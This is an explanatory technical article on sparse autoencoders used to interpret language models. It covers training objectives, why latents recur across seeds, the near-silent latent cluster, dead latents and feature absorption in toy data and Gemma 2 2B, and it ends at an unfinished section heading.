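# Recurring latents produced by the training method in sparse autoencoders: feature absorption, dense latents and related cases

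## How a sparse autoencoder is trained, and what a repeated latent can show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few components, called latents, drawn from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for something a person can recognise, such as French text or an open quotation mark. Since about 2023, much of the work on how language models operate internally has relied on latents.

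Certain kinds of latent recur across models and training runs. Some fire on a large share of all tokens, some come in opposite pairs, and some fail to fire on cases they should cover. Researchers often can't tell whether such a latent reflects the model, the text the model processes, or the SAE's own training, and what they can conclude from finding one depends on which it is.

### Activations, directions and superposition

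A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers at a given point inside the model are called its activations at that point. For each token, they form a vector, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019.

Most of the SAEs discussed below work on the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Both compute an update and add it to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer L as a running sum:

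h(L) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(L) + MLP(L)]

Here h(0) is the vector that represents the token before the first layer. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the relevant computation unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a property such as "this text is in French" corresponds to one fixed direction φ. The dot product of φ with the activation measures how strongly the property is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the activation shifts the model's output accordingly. This works for many properties, but probably not all. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026)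 describes evidence that some models place the days of the week on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. It also describes a rival account in which the circle consists of several correlated one-dimensional features.

A feature here is a property that the network represents. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) argued that a network can represent more than n features in such a space by giving them directions that overlap, which is called superposition. It showed small artificial networks doing this, with features arranged as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

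Shi and colleagues give a minimal example of superposition, in which two features are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p. The first feature is read as h when h is positive and as 0 otherwise, and the second is read the same way from −h. This readout fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.05 it recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, whereas a linear readout recovers 50% at any p. Superposition therefore loses little information when features are rare and the readout is nonlinear, and an SAE assumes roughly these conditions. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things motivated the hypothesis, but such neurons can also arise when there are no more features than dimensions.

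### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation x with n entries, an SAE with m latents computes

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

where m is usually several times n and sometimes thousands of times n. Row i of the encoder matrix E, together with the bias bᵢ, decides when latent i fires and how strongly. Column i of the decoder matrix D is the direction that latent i writes into the reconstruction x̂. Nothing forces the row and the column to agree, a freedom that matters for several of the odd latents described later. The function σ makes the entries of z non-negative and most of them zero. A latent is active on a token when its entry is above zero. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and the density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it is active.

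Training runs over activations from a large body of text, and the usual loss has two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, S, penalizes the use of latents, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The loss doesn't include labels or concepts, or measure what the network later does with the activation. Any interpretable latents are a by-product of reconstructing well with few components.

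The natural choice for S is the number of active latents, but a small change to a weight almost never alters that count. Its gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and gradient-based training cannot use it directly. Early SAEs instead used the L1 penalty, the sum of the entries of z. This penalty makes activations too small, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) attributes to L1 penalizing the size of an activation as well as its presence. Suppose one latent with a decoder direction of length 1 should have the value a. The loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the latent's value is too small even when its direction is exactly right. Halving every entry of z and doubling every decoder column also halves the L1 penalty, without changing the reconstruction or switching off any latents. Training usually prevents this by holding the decoder columns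 at length 1.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of z on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the main loss is the reconstruction error alone and k fixes the sparsity directly. Latents that never make the top k get no training signal and can die, meaning they stop firing altogether. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in some runs. Gao and colleagues reduced this by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining error. With both changes, 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

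TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, however much information the activation holds. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the B × k largest latent values across a batch of B tokens, so the number of active latents can vary by token. In one of the paper's SAEs, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. Under this rule, whether a latent is active on a token depends on which other texts are in the batch. To avoid this after training, the SAE switches to a fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest value kept in each batch over many batches.

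In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, values above it stay unchanged, and the penalty is the actual number of active latents. Because that number changes in jumps, it gives no useful gradient for learning the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the loss averaged over many tokens does change smoothly as a threshold moves, because a slightly higher threshold cuts off slightly more tokens. They use a straight-through estimator to approximate the slope of this average loss from the tokens whose values fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

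All four mechanisms push the SAE to describe a token with fewer or weaker active latents, but the resulting SAEs differ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs tend to have more dense latents (those active on over 10% of tokens) than Gated SAEs, an earlier design trained with an L1 penalty. With either approach, dense latents make up under 0.06% of the latents in an SAE with about 131,000. Still, if the number of latents of some kind depends on the sparsity mechanism, the network cannot fully explain that number.

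### Latents, features and two kinds of recurrence

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for what the network represents and for what the SAE learned. Shi and colleagues reserve "latent" for what the SAE learned because, they argue, the method has not yet established that the two match. The researcher chooses the number of latents, so an SAE with 30 million latents is not evidence that the network represents 30 million features.

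Good reconstruction does not establish a match either. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing a latent in every possible direction, but it would reveal no structure. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. They measured matches by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. A plain TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them on the same kind of data. The true directions were random and their features were unrelated to one another, unlike in language,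 so these recovery rates should not be expected to carry over to a real model. But the experiment still shows that an SAE can get a respectable reconstruction score while failing almost completely to find the features.

Because the true features of a language model are unknown, researchers often settle for checking whether a latent recurs. They train a second SAE with a different seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights, and look for the latent again. "Recurring" can mean two things here.

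A latent can repeat in the sense that SAEs from different training runs contain nearly the same direction. The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so comparing runs requires matching latents by their decoder directions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) train many SAEs that differ only in seed and take one as the anchor. For each latent in the anchor, they count the share of other runs that contain a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly loose, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but it is far above what chance would produce. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random directions would rarely reach 0.2.

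The same type of latent can also recur with a different direction in each SAE. For example, two SAEs might each contain a dozen latents that fire on a third of all tokens, yet have none of those directions in common. Matching latents by cosine similarity would miss this, so a researcher compares a property that defines the type, such as density (how often a latent fires) or the presence of a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction.

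*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier findings as a puzzle because SAEs trained with different seeds learn substantially different latents that nevertheless span similar spaces. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the explanation that many different bases can describe the same space. For example, any two non-parallel directions in a plane span it, so two runs can find the same plane but learn two different directions each. A latent that doesn't recur may therefore still belong to something real, and its absence from another run is weak evidence that it was noise.

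### Where a recurring latent can come from

If a latent, or a type of latent, recurs reliably, one possible source is computation that the network learned. For example, a model that predicts text well has to track whether a quotation is still open, and every SAE trained on that model could find a direction that carries this information.

Repeated latents can also come from the text. Words differ in frequency, and some appear almost only together. A network with random weights still gives each token a consistent vector, so its activations keep much of this structure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, suggest that random networks may preserve or even amplify sparse structure already present in their input. They concede that this could be called a basic form of computation, which an SAE would then be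 describing correctly. Even so, the network would not have been trained to do it.

The third source is the SAE objective. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) asks whether strange latents reflect the network or an "SAE-imposed distortion", and derives conditions that the best solutions under an L1 penalty must meet for any dataset. One condition is that no latent is active only when another is. Many features of language are related in this way (the word "short" is present only when a word starting with S is), so the latents in a best solution cannot all track such features exactly, and feature absorption is one result. The analysis assumes that the SAE can assign the ideal value to every latent, which a real encoder only approximates.

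Shi and colleagues describe an even simpler example from Makelov and colleagues, in which the data come from just two overlapping clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, so the objective favours hundreds of latents that don't correspond to separate features.

The sources can also combine. Absorption, for example, requires both a sparsity objective and activations in which one feature implies another. A latent is method-induced when the autoencoder's objective or architecture explains its form and the studied network alone does not.

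Changing the seed leaves the network, the text and the objective exactly as they were, and this limits what recurrence can show. Imagine an SAE with 1,000 latents, of which 700 capture real features and 300 are artefacts of the objective. Suppose that both sorts return under a new seed 90% of the time. Then 630 real latents and 270 artefacts return, and the share of real ones among them is 630 out of 900, or 70%, the same as at the start. In Bayes' rule, the odds that a latent is real get multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

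P(returns | real) / P(returns | artefact) = 0.9 / 0.9 = 1

Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so finding the latent in ten more seeds would not change them either. The figures are invented, but equal probabilities are plausible, because an objective that favours a form in one run should favour it in the next.

The result depends on the assumed return rates. If artefacts returned only 30% of the time, the ratio would be 3 and the share of real latents would rise to 87.5%. If artefacts returned 90% of the time and real features only 60%, recurrence would be evidence against a latent being real, and the share would fall to about 61%. Recurrence is strong evidence that a latent is not an accident of one run. If accidents return 2% of the time and real features 90%, a single return multiplies the odds of a real feature over an accident by 45, but it also raises the odds of an artefact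 over an accident.

To tell the sources apart, then, researchers need experiments in which they predict different outcomes. The main ones are:

- Change the seed and retrain on the same activations, which exposes accidents of a single run.
- Remove a subspace from the activations, such as the one that a group of latents spans, then retrain and see whether latents of the same type form again.
- Randomise the network's weights and train an SAE on the result, since a latent that still appears does not need learned computation.
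- Use synthetic data with known features, where any mismatch between latents and features comes from the SAE.
- Change the objective while keeping the network and the text fixed, and see which latents disappear.

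## The shared direction among almost-silent latents

The earliest case concerns latents that hardly ever fire. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on the MLP of a one-layer transformer, using an L1 penalty and about 8 billion activation vectors. Most of the 4,096 latents in their main SAE were interpretable, but 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million.

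Histograms of latent density on a log scale often had two peaks, which in one SAE were near 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Almost every latent around the higher-density peak had a recognisable meaning, while almost none around the lower-density peak did. Bricken and colleagues called the lower group the ultralow density cluster and judged it to be an artefact of SAE training, not a property of the transformer. They couldn't yet offer a mechanism, but they noticed that more of these latents died with longer training, as one would expect if they were already dying.

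### Nanda's replication

*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Neel Nanda, 2023) repeated the work on a public one-layer model with 2,048 MLP neurons. The SAE had 16,384 latents and trained on 2 billion tokens. About 60% of the latents, some 9,800, fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000 and formed a clearly separate peak in the distribution of firing frequencies. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the MLP activations, the model kept 92% of what the MLP contributes to its predictions, and removing the rare latents lowered this only to 91%.

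Anthropic's ultralow cluster made up only 7% of its SAE, though Anthropic's cut-off for the cluster was a hundred times stricter. Nanda suspected that resampling, the periodic resetting of unused latents, might explain why the share was smaller. Bricken and colleagues reset each unused latent to point toward an input that the SAE reconstructed badly. Nanda gave new random weights to any latent that fired on fewer than 1 token in 100,000.

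Of the rare latents, 97.5% had an encoder row with a cosine above 0.95 to the cluster's average row, in a space where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Their decoder columns, however, pointed in many different directions. Thousands of latents were therefore detecting nearly the same thing, but each added something different to the reconstruction when it fired.

Latents that share an encoder direction u can still differ in the length of the row and in the bias. Latent i fires when

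‖eᵢ‖(u·x) + bᵢ > 0, or equivalently u·x > −bᵢ/‖eᵢ‖

so each latent has its own threshold along the same line. A token that activates a latent with a high threshold also activates every latent with a lower one, and a token far enough out along u sets off nearly all of them. Nanda found such a token, on which 95% of the cluster fired, or roughly 9,300 latents at once.

Nanda then trained a second SAE on the same transformer with a new seed. A cluster formed again, and the average encoder directions of the two clusters had a cosine similarity of 0.96. In a summary that Anthropic published alongside its own paper, Nanda took this to suggest that the direction was "a true thing about the model". A reply under the original post tentatively attributed the direction to an artefact of SAE training that had picked up some odd property of transformers, and called the match across seeds the weirdest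 result of all.

Bricken and colleagues had already acknowledged that latents that recur between models might still come from the method, as long as the method produces them consistently. Their comparison was also more demanding than Nanda's, because it used two transformers trained from different seeds, while Nanda changed only the seed of the SAE.

Nanda also could not say what the direction meant. The texts that scored highest on it had no visible theme, and edits that seemed to preserve the meaning lowered the score. The direction was not concentrated in a few neurons, and it had no obvious relation to the mean MLP activation or to the main axes along which the activations vary. A bug in the replication let decoder columns drift away from length 1, and Nanda warned that this might have affected other results.

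### Retraining without the direction

Since the cluster took up most of the SAE, Nanda tried to get rid of it by training another SAE and keeping its weights orthogonal to the shared direction at every step. A cluster of rare latents formed anyway. These latents again had high cosine similarity with one another, but they shared a different direction.

If no cluster had formed, Nanda's original inference would have had more support. The rare latents would then have depended on something particular about that direction, and the transformer would have been the natural place to look for it. But the result wouldn't have been decisive, because an objective that drives useless latents towards a single best direction could also fail to form a cluster once that direction is unavailable.

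The new cluster is evidence against the inference, at least in its strong form. It suggests that this kind of SAE training will produce a large group of near-silent latents with a common encoder whether or not the original direction is available. The cluster may tend to form along that direction, but the direction can't be why a cluster forms. The match across seeds is then much less surprising, since training that favors one direction should arrive at it again on the same activations.

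Nanda describes the cosines in the new cluster only as significant and doesn't report whether the second direction also returns under a new seed. If it does, a ranked series of preferred directions would describe the results well. Researchers later ran a related test on dense latents by removing the subspace that those latents span and then retraining.

### Why dying latents might line up

A commenter under Nanda's post proposed that the rare latents were dying and had not finished. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so the closer it gets to death, the more slowly it moves, and a training run of ordinary length will catch many latents on the way. For a latent that contributes nothing to the reconstruction, the penalty favours an encoder direction w that minimises the average of

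ReLU(w·x + b)

over the data, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Geometrically, this is a search for a plane with nearly all of the data on one side. If one such plane is best, all dying latents drift towards it. If several are nearly as good, the latents settle on another one when someone forbids the first, which is what happened in the orthogonal run. The direction would also have no meaning to find, because the penalty selects it for silence in general and is indifferent to which few tokens still get through.

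The commenter pointed to another sign that these latents weren't working properly. Suppose the activation is a·d, where d is a latent's decoder direction and e is its encoder row. Ignoring the bias, the latent takes the value a(e·d), so it reconstructs the activation correctly only if e·d = 1. In Anthropic's plots, this product was close to 1 for ordinary latents but spread widely on both sides of 0 for the ultralow cluster. Nanda's SAE showed much the same pattern.

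Nanda found the account persuasive, but two observations fit it poorly. Latents that are falling silent should have strongly negative biases, but the commenter checked Nanda's SAE and found that the rare cluster did not. They should also fire less and less often. In Nanda's run they started firing more often at around 1.6 billion tokens, and by the end most had firing rates between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000. The repeated resets may have contributed, since they kept restarting the rarest latents until the cluster's firing rate rose above the cut-off.

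Templeton, Batson and Henighan proposed a more specific mechanism in February 2024 in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes. They reported that latents in the cluster put almost all of their encoder weight on a small number of transformer neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Ordinary latents put similar weight on these neurons but also have substantial weight on others. They hypothesised that the rarely firing latents never learned a useful decoder direction, so whenever one fired, the gradient pushed its activation down and its weights on all the other neurons shrank towards zero.

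That leaves the question of why the remaining weights should agree. Anthropic's 2023 SAEs subtracted a learned vector, the pre-encoder bias, from each activation before encoding it. A quiet neuron barely varies, so after the subtraction its input to the encoder is close to a constant cⱼ on every token. Suppose a gradient of size g pushes down the latent's value before the ReLU. With plain gradient descent and learning rate η, the bias and the weight on quiet neuron j change by

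Δb = −ηg

Δwⱼ = −ηg·cⱼ

The second change also lowers the latent's value on every token, because wⱼ multiplies the same cⱼ each time. Weights on quiet neurons therefore act as an extra negative bias. In an invented example, 50 quiet neurons, each with an input of −0.1 and a weight of 0.2, would lower the latent's value by 1 on every token. Training pushes the encoder weights of every dying latent along the same vector, −c, whatever their starting values. The decoder weights get no similar shared push, and Anthropic describes the decoder columns of these latents as indistinguishable from random.

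On this account, both sides in 2023 were partly right. The direction does carry information about the model, because the transformer determines which neurons are quiet, regardless of the SAE's seed. But that information is not very interesting, and the latents exist because the L1 penalty suppressed them before they became useful, so they are method-induced by the definition used here. The account could also explain why the commenter found no unusually negative biases in Nanda's SAE, if the weights on quiet neurons had the same effect as a negative bias.

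This account is preliminary, as Anthropic stressed. Nanda had reported that the direction was not sparse across neurons, which doesn't fit well with "a small number" of quiet neurons unless that number is well above a handful. The note also doesn't address the orthogonal retraining result, which the commenter's picture of several nearly equivalent planes accounts for more directly. Nor does the cluster always appear. When Nanda trained with the same settings on a two-layer model, using the MLP's output instead of its neuron activations, many of the unused latents died completely and few were almost silent.

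### What later training methods changed

At first, researchers tried to revive the latents. The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reported that more than half the latents in very large SAEs could be dead even with resampling, and introduced "ghost grads" as a replacement. This method runs the SAE a second time with only the dead latents, swaps the ReLU for an exponential so that they all receive a gradient, and trains them on whatever the live latents failed to reconstruct. In small models, it often left no dead latents. A month later, Anthropic had found a bug in its implementation and had seen little benefit on larger models.

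The new training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 dropped the pre-encoder bias, started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and raised the penalty gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. It also multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder column, which the team considered the most important change. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, without resampling or ghost grads. The old recipe often produced many dead or nearly identical latents in wide SAEs. Because the kind of network studied stayed the same, such a large difference is good evidence that the training method was responsible. It is unclear which part of the new recipe made the difference, since Anthropic did not test every change separately.

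A low count of dead latents doesn't prove that the almost-silent ones are gone. Anthropic counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire for 10 million samples. A latent that fires once in a million samples would fire about ten times in that period and count as alive, and even one with a density of 10⁻⁷ would have a 63% chance of counting as alive. The size of the SAE also matters. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in a later SAE by Templeton and colleagues were alive.

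Raising the penalty gradually also seems to help in other settings. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, found no problem with dead latents in L1 SAEs as long as the penalty rose linearly at the start of training. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents together, had dead latents when L0 was low, and an auxiliary loss designed for them reduced the number of dead latents.

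More recent work brings the studied network back into the explanation. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many networks and got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They split a latent's value before the ReLU into two terms, where w is the encoder row and μ is the mean activation:

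w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every token. If it is negative enough, no token can make up the difference, and the latent is dead before training starts. What matters is the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, which compares the size of the mean with the typical variation around it. For randomly chosen starting weights, Simon and colleagues derive

P(dead at the start) = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 tokens. At γ = 1 about one latent in 100,000 starts out dead, and at γ = 8 about 30% do. The limit is 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. In a TopK SAE, competition for the top k adds many more deaths. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with deaths from the ReLU and 0.89 with deaths from the top-k competition.

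This closely resembles the 2023 cluster, since in both cases a constant part of the encoder's input acts as a hidden negative bias. In Anthropic's account, that constant came from the pre-encoder bias, and dying latents turned towards it during training. Here it comes from the network's activations, and which latents start out facing the wrong way is random. Training repairs this slowly, because the SAE's bias has to learn the mean. The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues doesn't speed this up, since it gives no gradient to latents held below zero. Subtracting the mean beforehand works much better, and on AlphaFold3 it cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

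Centring still leaves many latents dead when the activations vary in only a few directions. In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 4 of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, and Simon and colleagues found that 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training after centring. Rescaling Evo1's activations to have equal variance in every direction eliminated the remaining dead latents. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, activations with fewer effective dimensions also have more dead latents.

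## Feature absorption in a spelling task

Counting how often each latent fires is enough to find dead latents and those that almost never fire. Feature absorption is harder to notice because it affects latents that appear to work normally. A latent may fire almost only on words that start with S, yet fail to fire on a few such words. On those words, a more specific latent fires and adds the "starts with S" direction along with its own. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the sparsity objective.

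Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it activates most strongly. These texts can reveal false positives but not false negatives, because they exclude every text on which the latent is inactive.

Absorption involves a parent feature and a child feature that is present only when the parent is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "short". *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently, for a parent and its children collapsing into one shared direction.

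### Four artificial features

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in data whose features they had chosen. They represented four features as perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space and built each data point by adding the vectors of the features present in it. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the points, and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each. They then used 100 million points to train an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty.

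When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each. Chanin and colleagues then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, while keeping it in 5% of the points overall. The SAE still recovered features 2 and 3 perfectly. The latent for feature 0 kept the right decoder direction, but its encoder gained a negative weight on feature 1, so it no longer fired when both features were present. The latent for feature 1 fired at the right times, but its decoder now output the sum of features 0 and 1.

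Both runs used the same objective, so a sparsity penalty alone does not produce absorption. The data must also contain a feature that implies another. Absorption can occur even when the data doesn't come from a neural network and the SAE has enough latents, since this one had exactly as many as there were features. It can also occur with or without superposition. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the 2024 post that first described these experiments, found the same pattern with ten overlapping features in nine dimensions.

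### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let f₀ be the direction of the parent and f₁ that of the child. Chanin and colleagues describe a family of SAEs with a parameter δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent's latent has encoder row e₀ and decoder column d₀, and the child's latent has e₁ and d₁:

e₀ = f₀ − δf₁ and d₀ = f₀

e₁ = f₁ and d₁ = f₁ + δf₀

There are no biases, so each latent takes the value ReLU(e·x). Three kinds of data point can occur:

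- If only the parent is present, x = f₀. The parent's latent has the value 1, the child's latent has the value 0, and the reconstruction is f₀.
- If both are present, x = f₀ + f₁. The parent's latent has the value 1 − δ and the child's latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₀ + (f₁ + δf₀), which equals f₀ + f₁.
- If neither is present, both latents are silent and the reconstruction is zero.

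The SAE reconstructs every input perfectly for any value of δ. It would make an error only if the child appeared without the parent, because the child's latent would then add part of the absent parent to the reconstruction. The hierarchy rules out that case, so the reconstruction error does not favor the clean solution during training.

The L1 penalty does give it a reason to prefer one value of δ over another. Write p₁₁ for the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ for the probability that only the parent is. The average sum of the two latent values is

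p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The penalty falls by p₁₁ for each unit of δ, so more absorption always lowers it if the child ever occurs. In the toy model, p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, so the penalty is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25 with full absorption.

These figures make absorption look somewhat more profitable than it usually is. The child's decoder column has length √(1 + δ²), which grows from 1 to about 1.41 as δ increases, but training usually holds decoder columns at length 1. If we shrink the column back to length 1, the child's latent has to take the value √(1 + δ²) to write the same vector, and the cost becomes

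p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀

At δ = 1 this is 0.05 × 1.414 + 0.20, or about 0.271. The reduction shrinks from 0.05 to 0.029, but the penalty still falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1. This version matches the trained SAEs in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, where the child's latent took the value 1.42, almost exactly √2, when both features were present.

The proof explains why training might move towards absorption, but it compares SAEs only within this one family, so it doesn't show that full absorption is better than every other solution.

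### Partial absorption

So far every feature that was present had a strength of exactly 1. This suits absorption well, because the child's latent can write a fixed amount of the parent and always be right. In a language model the strengths presumably vary, and a single latent that writes a fixed mixture cannot follow them. Chanin and colleagues therefore let the parent's strength vary around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 according to the original post. The SAE they trained responded as follows:

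| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Value of parent's latent | Value of child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The parent's latent still fires weakly in the second and third rows, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. The numbers fit the formula for columns of length 1 with δ at about 0.78. The child's latent takes the value √(1 + 0.78²) ≈ 1.27 and contributes 0.78 of the parent, and the parent's latent adds the missing 0.22 or 0.12. When the parent's strength is 0.75, the child's latent contributes slightly too much of the parent. The parent's latent can't go negative to correct this, so it switches off.

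The formula also suggests why training stopped short of full absorption. At δ = 0.78, the SAE already gets about 87% of the saving available at δ = 1. Raising δ further would add little to that saving and would leave the SAE unable to correct the parent's strength on many more points.

Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent took the value 0.67 instead of 1 on points with both features, a milder version of the same pattern. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a fourfold increase in the L1 coefficient reduced the parent's latent to zero on such points. When the child appeared alone, its latent took the value 0.70. If its decoder column was an equal mixture of the two directions, the SAE reconstructed half of the child and added half of the absent parent. Under the stronger penalty, the reduction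 in the L1 term outweighed that occasional error. Since few regularities in language are free of exceptions, this makes absorption a much broader concern than the proof alone would.

Chanin and colleagues checked whether these results were specific to the L1 penalty by using a BatchTopK SAE, which instead allows an average of k active latents per data point. The data had 12 perpendicular features. Feature 0 was present in 40% of the points, feature 1 in 60% of those, and each of the other ten in 15% of all points, independently. With k = 2, the same absorption pattern appeared between features 0 and 1.

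Absorption improves reconstruction here, whereas under L1 it lowered the penalty. An average point contains 0.40 + 0.24 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.14 features, so an SAE that uses one latent for each feature exceeds its budget of 2 and must leave something out. If the child's latent also covers the parent, the average drops to 1.90, which fits the budget. A budget comfortably above 2.14 would remove this reason for absorption, but the experiment doesn't cover that case.

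### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the first letter of a word, a property that anyone can check. Each prompt lists a few words with their first letters and ends with a new word whose first letter the model must supply. All the words are single tokens made of English letters. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, does this well, but it gets worse at spelling whole words as they get longer.

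For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activation at the new word and predicts whether the word starts with that letter. They trained the probes on 80% of the words and tested them on the rest. Each probe's weights also define a direction for its letter. They then used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind, and for each probe found the latent in each SAE whose encoder row was closest to the probe's direction.

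No SAE did as well as the probes. Chanin and colleagues scored the latents by F1, which combines precision (the fraction of the words a latent fires on that are correct) with recall (the fraction of the correct words it fires on) and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have low precision and high recall. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

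In an SAE on layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fired on every S word except "short", which the model can spell and the probe classifies correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", including "SHORT", fired there instead.

The decoder column of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. A cosine similarity of 0.12 is still well above chance, since random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have one of about 0.02.

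Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this contribution. They used ablation, which means setting one latent to zero and measuring what changes. They ran the activation through the SAE and added the reconstruction error back, so the model's output stayed the same until they intervened. They then measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25 letters. Zeroing latent 1085 on "short" reduced this difference by more than 6, while the effect of zeroing any other latent was well below 0.5.

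Latent 1085 could have had this effect through some other property of the word "short". To check, the researchers removed the part of its direction that lies along the "starts with S" probe and repeated the ablation. Ablating what remained had no significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the small component of latent 1085 that lies along the probe.

The probe is the evidence that the gap comes from the SAE rather than the model. It uses the same activation as the SAE, with one fixed direction for all S words, and it detects the letter in "short". If the model had failed to represent the letter on this word, or had represented it along an unrelated direction, the probe should have missed it too. So the model represents "starts with S" on "short" much as it does on other S words. The ablations support this conclusion but can't establish it on their own. They show that later layers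 use the vector that latent 1085 writes, which would be true whether the model or the SAE had combined the word with its letter.

Absorption could also explain the mixed results of an editing experiment. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by zeroing the latent for the true letter and activating the latent for another letter. This often worked in the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Such an edit should fail on words whose letter is represented by some other latent. The researchers did not check whether those were the words on which it failed, and edits generally worked better in the SAEs with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000.

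### Counting absorbed words

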